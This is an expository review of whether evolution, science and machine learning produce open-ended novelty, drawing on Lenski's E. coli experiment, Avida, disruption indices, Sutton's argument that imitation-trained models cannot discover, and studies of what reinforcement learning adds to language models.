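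Many automated systems ask a language model whether an idea is new. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, compared such judgements with those of human experts. They reconstructed 1,434 research questions from 746 published computer science papers and had language models write their own questions from the same background literature. The experts preferred the questions from the papers, but the language models used as judges rated the machine-written questions as highly novel and preferred them, especially when shown both together.

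The experts found many of the machine-written questions too narrow or too close to a single source. When Sinhahajari and colleagues asked the language models specifically about narrowness, the results came closer to the experts' opinion. Both evaluations have weaknesses. The automated scoring compared the best of five machine-written questions with one from a paper, which favours the machines. The papers were among the most cited in their fields, so the experts may have recognised some of the questions as successful ones.

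Judging historical novelty also requires knowing what others have done. *CliffSearch* (2026), which describes a system that evolves algorithms, reports that its language-model reviewers judge originality mostly from memory and recommends connecting them to a searchable database of earlier work. The system's own results have to be on record too. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) examines systems that look for hypotheses that would surprise a language model. If the model's beliefs stay fixed, the system can count minor variants of one result as separate discoveries. Banzhaf and colleagues would avoid this by updating the model after each result, whereas Taylor's fixed starting point would count a repeated breakthrough every time.

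## Whether evolution and science keep producing new things without limit

A process that has produced new things may still stop producing them. Calling evolution or science "open-ended" is therefore an empirical claim about the future as well as the past. Researchers have tested this claim using bacteria, self-copying computer programs, fossils and the records of science.

### Bacteria in a constant environment

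In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single ancestor. Each day, laboratory staff move a hundredth of every culture into fresh medium, where the bacteria multiply until they run out of glucose. Each population grows about a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations of doubling. Every 500 generations the staff freeze samples, which they can later revive to compete against their descendants. According to *Simulating the host niche*, the experiment has passed 80,000 generations.

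Biologists often assume that a population in an unchanging environment will eventually reach a fitness peak and stop improving. In 2013 Michael Wiser and colleagues tested this by fitting two curves to the first 50,000 generations. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give the formulas, in which w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations:

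- **Bounded curve (hyperbola):** w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4,431)
- **Unbounded curve (power law):** w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950

The bounded curve never reaches a fitness of 1.7007. The power law passes that value after about 52,000 generations and has no maximum, but it rises ever more slowly. It reaches 2 after about 286,000 generations, which would take the laboratory some 120 years, and 3 after about 20 million, which would take some 8,400 years. The power law fitted the data better. When Wiser and colleagues fitted both curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law predicted later fitness accurately, while the bounded curve predicted too little improvement.

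Lenski and colleagues then ran more than 1,100 new competitions with nine of the populations to compare both predictions with the fitness gained up to generation 60,000.

| Gain in fitness | Generations 40,000–50,000 | Generations 50,000–60,000 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded curve | 0.8% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Power law | 2.1% | 1.7% | 3.9% |
| Observed | 2.4% | 2.7% | 5.1% |

All nine populations improved, on average by nearly four times as much as the bounded curve predicted. In *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, Fink and Manhart (2026) reanalysed the earlier competitions by measuring fitness per daily cycle instead of per generation. The long-term trend stayed the same, but the ranking of the populations changed at almost every time point.

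Good and Desai (2014) show in *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* that a limited supply of improvements could still produce this pattern. In their simplest model, a population can gain each beneficial mutation only once, and mutations with larger benefits spread sooner. If half of the mutations worth 10 per cent are used up after 1,000 generations, it will take 10,000 generations to use up half of those worth 1 per cent, and 100,000 to use up half of those worth 0.1 per cent. With enough small improvements available, fitness could keep rising throughout the experiment even though it has a maximum.

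The simplest version of this model can match the fitness curve, so Good and Desai could rule it out only by counting mutations. The bacteria had about 60 mutations by generation 40,000, most of them probably beneficial, and roughly half of the 60 had appeared after generation 10,000, when fitness was already rising slowly. The simplest version could not match these counts, but more complicated models with a finite supply can match both the counts and the curve. The experiment has therefore ruled out particular limits but has not shown that there is no limit.

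There is also direct evidence that some improvements are running out. *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution* (2024) reports that beneficial insertion mutations, in which extra DNA lands in a gene, became much scarcer over 50,000 generations. But insertions usually disrupt genes, so their decline is weaker evidence that subtler improvements are running out.

### Citrate, and why fitness is not novelty

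A bacterium can become fitter without doing anything new, for instance by starting to grow slightly sooner after each transfer. Higher fitness in these competitions does not mean faster growth in isolation. *The stagnation paradox* reports that the evolved populations produce fewer cells than their ancestor when each grows alone. The power law therefore describes continued improvement, which could consist entirely of refinements to the same way of life.

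The experiment's most striking novelty arose in one population, which began to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen after about 31,000 generations. *E. coli* normally cannot do this. The medium contains far more citrate than glucose (1,700 micromoles per litre against 139) because laboratories kept using a recipe from 1950, according to *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*. The bacteria gained the ability when a duplication placed a copy of an existing transport gene beside a DNA switch that is active in oxygen. The new ability made the standard fitness test unusable for this population, so Lenski and colleagues had to exclude it from the measurements that provide their best evidence for continuing improvement.

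In 2008 Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski replayed this population's evolution from frozen samples of different ages. Citrate use evolved again in some replays, all of which started from generation 20,000 or later. The researchers concluded that earlier mutations had made the final step possible or more likely.

Scott Minnich, Carolyn Hovde and Dustin Van Hofwegen disputed how rarely citrate use evolves. In 2016 they reported 46 independent citrate-using mutants, some of which appeared within about a dozen generations when they selected directly for growth on citrate. They attributed the long wait in Lenski's experiment to its conditions. In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) noted that no other flask had produced citrate users in another 20 years.

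The two results are compatible. A mutant that can barely use citrate has a large advantage when there is little else to eat, but a much smaller one when fresh glucose arrives every day and rivals are quickly improving at using it. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* likewise concludes that the ability could evolve only in a lineage that kept its potential to adapt until competition eased. So how rare an innovation is depends on both the environment and the mutations required.

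The innovation also gave other bacteria a new source of food. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015), in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, report that bacteria unable to use citrate survived alongside the citrate users by living on glucose and on carbon compounds that the citrate users released. The two types coexisted for more than 10,000 generations before the non-users died out, so the number of ways of life can fall as well as rise.

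Even in the other flasks, the fixed recipe does not fully determine what selection favours. *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection* describes separate lineages that coexisted for over 10,000 generations in some populations, probably because of ecological interactions. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* reports that the value of several early beneficial mutations depends on how common they are.

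### Programs that copy themselves

Around 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a computer world of short programs that copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. He wrote the first program, which was 80 instructions long. Mutations soon produced "parasites" about half that length, which reproduced by running their neighbours' copying code, and then hosts that resisted them. Nobody had programmed either strategy. Eventually, though, the runs produced only minor variations.

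Avida, a later system of the same kind, can also reward programs with extra processing time for performing logic tasks. Wiser (2015), in *An Analysis of Fitness in Long-Term Asexual Evolution Experiments*, ran 20 populations in each of three Avida environments:

| Rewarded tasks | Generations | Better-fitting curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | Power law |
| 9 | 200,000 | Bounded |
| 77 | 200,000 | Power law |

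In the environments with no tasks and with 77 tasks, fitness kept rising, although it repeatedly seemed to have leveled off until longer runs showed otherwise. With nine tasks, fitness did level off. Performing all nine multiplies fitness by about 2^25, or 34 million, and 16 of the 20 populations had reached roughly that level by the end. After that, they could improve only by copying themselves more efficiently, which brought tiny gains by comparison.

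A measure can also rise steadily towards a limit set by its definition. Adami, Ofria and Collier (2000), in *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, define a genome's complexity as the amount of information it holds about its environment. In Avida, a genome is a program written with 28 possible instructions. In the simplest version of the measure, a position counts as 0 if any of the 28 would work there and as 1 if only one would. A program with 40 positions of the first kind and 60 of the second therefore has a complexity of 60, and no program of that length can score more than 100. Adami and colleagues argue that natural selection forces complexity up in a fixed environment, provided the population is large and reproduces asexually.

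Richer environments can postpone the plateau, but programmers still fix the possibilities in advance, as they did in POET. Taylor argues that the more radical kinds of novelty depend on the building blocks of organisms and the laws of their environment, and especially on parts that can act in more than one domain. For example, the jawbones that became part of the ear could conduct sound as well as bear loads. A computer instruction that adds two numbers has no comparable side effects unless someone programs them.

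### Comparing programs with fossils

In the 1990s, Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed a way to compare artificial evolution with the fossil record. Their "activity statistics" count how many units of time each component of a system, such as a genotype or a family of animals, survives. A high count suggests that selection is preserving the component.

Components can also survive by luck, so the researchers run a "neutral shadow", a copy of the system in which births and deaths occur at the same rate but selection is random. If almost nothing in the shadow lasts more than 50 time steps, a component that lasts 200 has probably survived because it is useful. Bedau, Packard and their colleagues called evolution unbounded if useful components kept appearing and total activity kept growing. The fossil record of animal families passed this test, while the artificial systems they examined did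 not.

The comparison favours the fossils in some respects. Younger rocks are more plentiful and better studied, which exaggerates the growth in the number of families, and palaeontologists decide what counts as a family. Nobody can run a neutral shadow of life on Earth, so the researchers had to assume that families persisted because they were well adapted.

In 2001 Alastair Channon reported that Geb, a simulated world of creatures controlled by evolving neural networks, also passed the test. The test was probably too easy, because its statistics measure whether new components arise and last but not how different they are from earlier ones. The other explanation, that a small simulation was open-ended in the same way as life on Earth, is less plausible.

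### Is research becoming less productive?

Science has no neutral model to serve as a baseline, but its output can be compared with the effort put into it. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of some output divided by the effective number of researchers, which they estimate by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. For computer chips, the output is the number of transistors on a chip, which grew by about 35 per cent a year from the early 1970s. Keeping up that rate took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity fell to about an eighteenth of its original level, halving roughly every ten years. Bloom and colleagues also found that research productivity fell for crop yields, medicine and the United States economy as a whole.

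These results depend on treating a constant percentage as a constant amount of progress. A 35 per cent increase adds 805 transistors to a chip with 2,300, the number in an early processor, but 805 million to a chip with 2.3 billion. If progress is measured by transistors added, each researcher became about 56,000 times more productive. The economist Thomas Philippon argued in 2022 that productivity across whole economies has grown by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages. If he is right, some of the apparent decline in research productivity comes from the choice of measure.

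Even a real decline would not show that ideas are running out. Each further 1 per cent gain in the fitness of Lenski's bacteria takes longer than the last, yet the curve that their fitness follows has no maximum. Bloom and colleagues' figures suggest that steady percentage growth requires ever more research effort. But these figures measure improvement rather than novelty, since engineers can double the number of transistors on a chip by refining an existing design.

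### Is research becoming less disruptive?

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk tried to measure novelty more directly in *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (2023). They reasoned that if a paper makes earlier work obsolete, later authors will cite it without citing the papers it was based on. Their index is

CD = (a − b) / (a + b + c),

where a is the number of later papers that cite only the paper in question, b the number that cite both it and its references, and c the number that cite only its references. If these numbers are 6, 2 and 2, the index is 0.4. It ranges from −1 for work that consolidates earlier research to 1 for work that displaces it. Across 45 million papers, Park and colleagues found that the average fell by more than 90 per cent between 1945 and 2010. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant, so the average fell largely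 because there were many more of the other kind.

In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues argued that errors in the data had produced much of the decline. If a database is missing a paper's reference list, it can't show that later papers cite those references, so b and c are both 0 and the index is a/a = 1, the highest possible score, whatever the paper contains. Such gaps are more common in older records, which makes older work look more disruptive. Holst and colleagues also said that a fault in plotting software had hidden these papers from the original charts.

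Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that the decline remains statistically significant when they exclude or adjust for papers without references, even in the dataset their critics preferred. But with millions of papers, even a tiny change will be statistically significant. The size of the decline matters more, and that remains in dispute. Alexander Petersen and colleagues raised a separate problem in 2023, which is that reference lists have grown longer. If ten more papers in the earlier example cited only the references, the index would halve to 0.2, even though the original paper had not changed.

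A lower average would not show that science is running out of new ideas either, because a field can produce as many radical papers as before while its routine output grows. Citations show how later authors used a paper, which depends on their citing habits as well as on how new the paper was.

### What a finite record can show

As with the physics journals discussed earlier, no finite record can show that a process will continue forever. In Wiser's Avida populations with no rewarded tasks, programs could become fitter only by copying themselves in fewer steps. Their fitness must have a limit, because no program can copy itself in less than one step, yet the unbounded curve fitted a million generations of data better than the bounded one did. The power law's good fit to the data from Lenski's bacteria therefore cannot show that their fitness has no limit.

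A finite record can still rule out particular limits, as the later competitions ruled out the bounded curve fitted to Lenski's bacteria. It can also test predictions about the near future. Evidence about the cause of a slowdown is often more informative than the shape of a curve. We know that fitness levelled off in the nine-task version of Avida because most populations had completed all the tasks the programmers had listed, but nobody has a comparable list for the living world or for science.

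Taylor, following Banzhaf and colleagues, distinguishes theoretical open-endedness, which would never end, from effective open-endedness, which lasts as long as anyone could need. Even a finite space can allow effective open-endedness if it is as large as the space of possible proteins. Evidence can support the claim that evolution and science are effectively open-ended over the periods we have records for.

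## Whether training a neural network differs in kind from search

Evolution and science can build on new things only because each has a way to remove failures. In May 2026 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued that a neural network trained only on examples has no way to do this and so cannot make discoveries. Some replies treat training as a kind of search, while others treat evolution as a kind of fitting. On either view, training would differ from search only in degree.

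### Sutton's argument

Sutton made the argument in a recorded talk, which The Decoder describes. It can be set out in five steps:

1. Discovery requires variation, evaluation and selective retention, as Campbell also held.
2. A model trained only on examples produces outputs that resemble them. When an output is good, the reason is usually that the examples were good.
3. A truly new output goes beyond the examples, so their quality is no guarantee of its own.
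4. The model has no other way to test the output. It may produce something both new and good by luck, but it cannot recognise it.
5. Nobody keeps or builds on a success that goes unrecognised, so it is not a discovery.

Sutton illustrates this with an old joke about a paper whose good parts are not novel and whose novel parts are not good. He says an unrecognised novelty "flickers away and is lost".

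Suppose a chemist asks a model for new catalysts, and one suggestion in 1,000 works. The chance that 1,000 independent suggestions include at least one success is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. But if the chemist picks one suggestion from the list at random, the chance that it works is still 1 in 1,000. A perfect test would find a working catalyst whenever the list contained one. A test that accepted every working catalyst and 1 per cent of the others would leave about ten failures for each success. Generating more suggestions makes a success more likely, but the chemist still has to evaluate them to find it.

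Sutton exempts systems that have an evaluator, which can be a person who picks the best of several images or a clear test such as checkmate, a valid proof or a program that runs correctly. His examples of systems capable of true discovery include AlphaGo, AlphaFold and the programming tool Claude Code. His claim is about "ordinary" generative AI, which does not evaluate its own output as it runs. Many current language models have learned from rewards or can run tests, so they fall at least partly outside his claim.

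The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* (2026) accepts the core of Sutton's argument but objects that his own counterexamples contradict the part about language models. One of them, Claude Code, is built on a language model.

AlphaFold fits Sutton's argument less well. It learned to predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, largely by training on shapes that experimenters had already measured. It also learned from known structures to estimate how reliable each part of a prediction is. A network can therefore acquire an evaluator through pattern fitting, which weakens the fourth step. Sutton could reply that such an evaluator is trustworthy only for new proteins that behave like known ones, and that experiments are still needed to establish which proteins those are.

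### Imitation and experience

Sutton had made a broader objection in *Richard Sutton*, an earlier interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that language models learn what a person would say, not what will happen, and that they have no goal to make one answer better than another. Patel replied that the models do make predictions, about the next piece of text, and that training corrects them when they are wrong. Sutton answered that the next word is the model's own action, that the model does not predict how the world will respond to that action, and that a surprising response does not change the model.

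Patel also suggested that imitation could give a model a starting point, because a model that has learned from human text will get some answers right, and reinforcement learning can then improve on them. Sutton did not rule this out in principle, but he said that methods built on human knowledge had always lost in the end to methods that learned from experience and could use more computing power.

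They also disagreed about people. Patel described the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of seal hunting in the Arctic, which involves too many steps for anyone to work out alone. Young hunters have to copy their elders, and the culture has learned over generations what works. Sutton accepted this account, but considered imitation a small addition to the trial-and-error learning that people share with other animals.

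The seal hunters show that one process can contain both fitting and search. A young hunter learns by fitting examples, while the community varies its methods and keeps the successful ones. Human writing likewise contains the results of many tests, so a language model can acquire those results without running the tests itself. To add new results, it needs a way to test something that nobody has written about.

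### Two networks that draw the same skull

Fitting and search might also produce different networks even when the outputs are the same. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, using the skull image that users evolved on Picbreeder. They rearranged the skull's network into regular layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to reproduce the image by gradient descent.

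The two skulls look identical. Each unit in these networks responds to positions in the picture, so the researchers could draw its activity as a picture too. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the gradient-trained network, the two sides do not match until the final layer. Kumar and colleagues call this organisation "fractured" because the network handles one regularity in several unconnected pieces, and "entangled" because features that should be independent affect one another.

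This might matter when someone changes a single weight. In the Picbreeder network, changing one weight alters how far the skull's mouth opens, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the gradient-trained network, every such change distorts the picture without producing a meaningful variation. Someone looking for new faces similar to this skull would therefore do much better with the Picbreeder network.

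Kumar and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the order of events. Symmetry appeared among the skull's ancestors between generations 20 and 36, long before any of them looked like a skull, and later pictures inherited it. Gradient descent was instead optimizing for the finished picture from the start.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same fault. GPT-3, an early model, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but gave the wrong total for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right. They acknowledge that this doesn't show whether GPT-4 had a single method of adding or had seen more examples of each kind.

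The experiment covers only a few pictures drawn by small networks, and it does not isolate the cause. Picbreeder's networks started small and grew, and its users may have favoured symmetry because people find it attractive. Kumar and colleagues also point out that when Woolley and Stanley used evolution to reproduce Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets, the resulting networks were more bloated than the originals. If bloat is a sign of the same disorder, the disorder comes more from aiming at a fixed target than from gradient descent. The experiment would then support the stepping-stone argument rather than a difference between search and fitting.

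Later experiments show that gradient descent can produce better-organised networks. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) scored networks by the share of weights that could change slightly while the picture remained recognisable. The researchers repeatedly removed units that duplicated others and retrained the rest, which in one case cut a network from 5,477 weights to 343. The resulting networks scored above zero on all three pictures tested, while networks produced by three standard ways of removing weights scored zero. The best number of layers varied by picture, and networks with fewer or more layers did worse.

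Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed what the network has to minimise. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's internal activity, and rewarded the first for making that activity easy to compress as well as for getting its task right. This produced more regular patterns inside networks that drew a butterfly. They also tried the method on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at 97 as hours do at 12. In one ordinary run, a network fitted its training problems in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve problems it had not seen. The fastest version of the new method typically solved unseen problems in about a twelfth as many steps as ordinary training.

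Two of the researchers, Lehman and Stanley, had also worked on the skull comparison, which suggested that well-organised networks might require open-ended search. The new results suggest that they may not. But Sheppard and colleagues modelled their method on the regularity they had seen in Picbreeder's networks, so they learned what to aim for from an open-ended search.

### How often a model's guesses are discoveries

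Sutton attributes a model's new and good outputs to luck. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) sets limits on how often this luck should occur. It starts with a statistical method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher lists 100 birds, and 12 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to an unlisted species is about 12 per cent. The paper's equivalent for training data is the monofact rate, μ, which is the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data. It indicates how much remains unseen.

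A model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives to groups of statements match how often such statements occur. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala showed in 2024 that a calibrated model must give unseen statements a total probability of roughly μ. If almost all unseen statements are false and nothing distinguishes the true ones, as they assumed, the model must make false statements at about that rate.

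Uzunoglu and colleagues add a "frontier" of unseen statements that are plausible given the data but not settled by them. Each has a probability of being true between α and β. The model should then produce between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β) true frontier statements (discoveries) for every false one (an error). That means one error per discovery if half of the frontier statements are true, and four to nine if 10 to 20 per cent are.

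If the model is well calibrated and the training set is large, the expected share of its output that consists of discoveries lies between

α(1 − ρ)μ and βμ,

where ρ is the share of its unseen output that falls outside the frontier. For example, with μ = 0.3, α = 0.1, β = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, between 1.5 and 6 per cent of its statements would be discoveries.

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the prediction that discoveries increase with μ. They trained two openly available language models on materials known by November 2024 and asked them for formulas that had entered the database by September 2025. In a second task, the models had to find a single change to a stretch of DNA that would produce a given pattern of gene activity. In both tasks, the models found more correct answers as the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent. The trend remained when they held the diversity of the materials data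 constant, but disappeared when repeated training on the same data made a model less well calibrated.

These results fit Sutton's argument in one respect. On the materials task, when the test examples came from the same collection as the training data, wrong answers increased along with right ones, and the researchers needed the database to tell which were right. But the right answers were not luck in the ordinary sense, because their number depended on a measurable property of the data.

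The limits are hard to apply to a real model because nobody knows α and β for a whole science. The upper limit also rises with calibration error, so training that moves a model away from the frequencies in its data can raise that limit. The test counted only exact matches with recorded answers, and would have missed a better material that was not in the database.

### Evolution as fitting

Another way to challenge the contrast is to liken evolution to training. *Direct-fit to nature* (Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020) calls evolution "a blind fitting process" and argues that brains and artificial networks work in a similar way. In this view, all three adjust a very large number of parts to fit the world without representing the rules behind it, and people mistake the results for elegant design.

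Their argument relies on the difference between interpolation, which is predicting cases within the range of the examples, and extrapolation, which is predicting cases outside it. Suppose someone measures the height of a thrown ball ten times during its first second in the air. A flexible curve drawn through the points will give good estimates for other moments in that second, but it may be wildly wrong for the next second. Someone who knows that the path is a parabola can predict the next second too, until the ball hits the ground.

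Hasson and colleagues argue that interpolation becomes very powerful when the examples cover most of what can happen, although scientists usually value extrapolation more highly. FaceNet, a network for recognising faces, learned from 200 million images of 8 million people and could then recognise people it had never seen. They say the same network would do poorly on East Asian faces if its examples were all Western. More varied examples extend the range in which interpolation works, without the network needing a general theory of faces.

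Science sometimes has to go outside that range. When Le Verrier extrapolated Newton's laws to unseen planets, he was right about Neptune and wrong about Vulcan. The laws had fitted the known planets very well, but he could not tell from that where they would fail. He could learn this only from further observations, so extrapolation depends on evaluation even when a scientist has a real rule to extrapolate from.

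The fitting view also leaves out where the examples come from. FaceNet received its images from engineers, whereas organisms and scientists partly create the situations that test them. Fish with swim bladders made a new habitat for worms, and chemists make new substances to see how they behave. Hasson and colleagues define direct fit as using repeated adjustment to pursue an objective, which also describes many searches, so evolution could be a fitting process in this sense and still be a search.

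### Evolution as learning from examples

Leslie Valiant, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of learning, made a more exact comparison in 2007, which Feldman (2018), in *Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions*, explains and extends. Imagine a bacterium that would benefit from making an enzyme only when one sugar is present and another is absent. Valiant represents the best response to every condition as an "ideal function". The organism has its own function, and its performance is the degree to which the two agree over the conditions it meets. In the simplest version,

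performance = 1 − 2 × (share of wrong responses),

so an organism that responds correctly three quarters of the time scores 0.5, and one that responds at random scores about 0.

At each step, a mutation rule produces a limited number of variants. Selection picks a variant that performs measurably better, or a neutral one if none does. A class of functions is "evolvable" if this process gets close to any ideal function in the class in a number of steps that does not grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

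A learner that sees random examples with their correct answers can imitate any evolutionary process in this model, but evolution cannot imitate every such learner, because it receives only an overall score for each variant, while the learner can examine a single mistake. Feldman had shown earlier that evolution in this model can acquire exactly what can be learned from such scores alone. Here Feldman proves that if responses are only right or wrong, evolution cannot reliably acquire rules that require many conditions to hold at once across every mixture of circumstances an organism might meet.

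The result changes if responses can be partly right. A bacterium can make slightly more or less of an enzyme, and selection can favour a small move in the right direction. Those rules become evolvable when the penalty grows with the square of the error, as in the earlier example of a one-weight network. Feldman also proves this for functions that add up weighted evidence and respond when the total passes a threshold, provided few cases fall too close to the threshold.

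Valiant's model gives a precise sense in which evolution is learning, but it fixes the ideal function before evolution starts. It can describe how a bacterium comes to regulate an enzyme, but not how producing the enzyme became useful. Kauffman would object that nobody could have written down the ideal function for a swim bladder before swim bladders existed.

### How evolution could generalise

A good learner can handle new cases as well as remember old ones. Richard Watson and his colleagues have argued that evolution can also generalise, even though selection cannot favour a trait for benefits it has not yet produced. Their models use gene networks, in which genes turn one another up or down as an organism develops. Selection on the strengths of these connections has the same mathematical form as a simple kind of learning in neural networks. Traits that have succeeded together become linked,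 so later mutations tend to change them together.

In *How Evolution Learns to Generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2015) exposed simulated organisms to environments that favoured three patterns from a family of 16, then tested whether the organisms' gene networks could also produce the rest. A network can overfit, reproducing the patterns already selected and little else. Making the environment slightly unpredictable helped, as did penalising connections between genes. These correspond to two standard remedies for overfitting in machine learning, adding noise and penalising complicated models.

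*Resolving the paradox of evolvability with learning theory* (Kounios, Clune and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to a rugged fitness landscape with 100 genes and 100 traits. None of 1,000 simulated populations reached the highest peaks when each gene controlled one trait, but all 1,000 did with a highly evolved gene network. The mutations were still undirected, but the network biased their effects on the body towards combinations of traits that had worked well together on lower peaks.

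This bears on Kronfeldner's objection that knowledge guides scientists' guesses while nothing similar guides mutations. In the simulations, past selection made useful variants of the whole organism more frequent, but only because the high and low peaks had a common structure. Past selection could not have this effect on a landscape with random fitness values, which has no pattern to generalise from. The simulations do not show how often natural landscapes are regular enough for it to occur.

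### From small mutations to gradient descent

Gradient descent calculates which way to change each weight, while mutation tries changes at random, which might seem a difference in kind. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that the two methods agree on average when the mutations are very small. Their evolutionary method changes a single network in three steps:

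1. Add a small random number to every weight, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. If the loss does not increase, keep the change.
3. If the loss increases by ΔL, keep the change with probability e^(−βΔL), and otherwise undo it. The number β sets how strict the selection is (it is unrelated to the β above).

A mutation and its exact opposite are equally likely to arise. If one lowers the loss slightly, the other raises it slightly, and the method rejects the second a little more often. The random movements cancel out on average, which leaves a small drift downhill. Whitelam and colleagues show that the average change in a weight w per mutation is

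−(βσ²/2) × dL/dw,

which is gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2.

Gradient descent is much faster than mutation in the network with one weight. At w = 1, where the slope was −16, one step of gradient descent moved the weight to 1.8. With β = 1 and σ = 0.01, the average mutation moves it by only 0.00005 × 16 = 0.0008, less than a tenth of a typical random change, so reaching 1.8 would take about 1,300 mutations on average. Mutation moves the weight in the same direction as gradient descent on average, but finds that direction by trial instead of calculating it.

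The proof supports the view of Hubinger and colleagues that training is a search through possible weights. It also makes it hard to argue that blind mutation can discover things but gradient descent cannot, at least when both start from the same network and use the same loss. Any difference in kind must come from something the proof leaves out.

The correspondence with gradient descent leaves out much of evolution. Whitelam and colleagues say that methods which use interacting populations or change the structure of the network do not correspond to simple gradient descent. Picbreeder changed the structure of its networks, and living populations also recombine their genes and duplicate them in single large steps. Averaging also hides rare events. Only one of Lenski's twelve populations evolved to feed on citrate, and an average over all twelve would miss most of what made that lineage interesting.

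The proof also assumes a fixed loss, just as Valiant's model assumes a fixed ideal function. Both equivalences hold for the part of evolution in which a population improves at a fixed task, but they don't cover changes in the task itself, which defenders of open-ended search think matter most.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or sharpen old ones?

Sutton's exemption for reinforcement learning raises the question of whether such training lets a language model find new answers. A model rewarded for correct answers to problems that a program can check scores higher than its "base model", which has only learned to predict text. But perhaps the base model could already find the same answers, only less often.

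Reinforcement learning can produce abilities that a model did not learn by imitation. AlphaZero began with random weights and learned by playing against itself, so it had no human skill to build on. The dispute is over whether reinforcement learning also produces new abilities in models that start with a great deal of human knowledge.

Researchers usually compare how many problems the base model and the trained model each solve at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success per attempt is p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2 per cent of the time, and training raises the rate to 90 per cent on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 2 to 45 per cent. But with 256 attempts, the base model has a 99 per cent chance of solving each problem, while the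 trained model can solve only the first.

Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), they showed that standard training often improves a model's first attempt without widening the range of problems it can solve in many attempts, and sometimes narrows that range. This is to be expected because if every attempt at a problem fails, there is no success to reward, so the model learns nothing from problems just beyond its reach. Selection has the same limitation, since it cannot favour a mutation that has not occurred.

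*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* argues that a curriculum, a planned order of training problems, can take a model beyond this boundary. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 100,000 attempts and gets 16 attempts during training. Its chance of even one success to learn from is about 0.016 per cent. If practice on easier problems first raises its success rate to one in 50, that chance becomes about 28 per cent. A curriculum could therefore provide stepping stones, but somebody has to find problems that lead towards the hard one.

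Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined which parts of a model's answers change after reinforcement learning. They gave 120 problems from a difficult school mathematics competition to a small base model and to a version of it trained by reinforcement learning. At each step of an answer, they compared the tokens (words or fragments of words) to which the two models gave the highest probability. Where these differed, at about 4 per cent of tokens, they inserted the trained model's token, and the base model wrote the rest.

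| How the answer was written | Solved on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.00% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.23% |
| Same opening, with the base model's own top choice where the two disagreed | 14.74% |
| Trained model's choice where the two disagreed | 18.44% |
| Trained model alone | 19.32% |

A small share of the choices therefore accounts for about 90 per cent of the improvement, and the trained model's usual opening word alone accounts for about a third. This favours the view that the base model already had most of the necessary skills. But 4 per cent of an answer that averaged 6,217 tokens is about 250 choices, and each affected everything written after it. Similarly, a weak chess player who could consult a champion on two moves in every game might win far more often without becoming a better player.

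Zhang and colleagues also tested a simple version of the sharpening view. If training only makes likely answers likelier, a calculation should achieve the same result without training. They used a method that approximates raising the probability of each answer to the fourth power, which turns a 60–40 split between two answers into about 84–16. On an easier set of problems, this raised the base model's score from 71.1 to 73.5 per cent, compared with 84.4 for the trained model. It brought no consistent gain on the competition problems. So the training did more than make the base model's likely answers likelier.

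The mixed answers were more varied than the trained model's own. With 256 attempts per problem, they solved 67.5 per cent of the problems, compared with 61.4 per cent for the trained model. Reinforcement learning had therefore improved the model's choices but removed some approaches that the base model could still produce.

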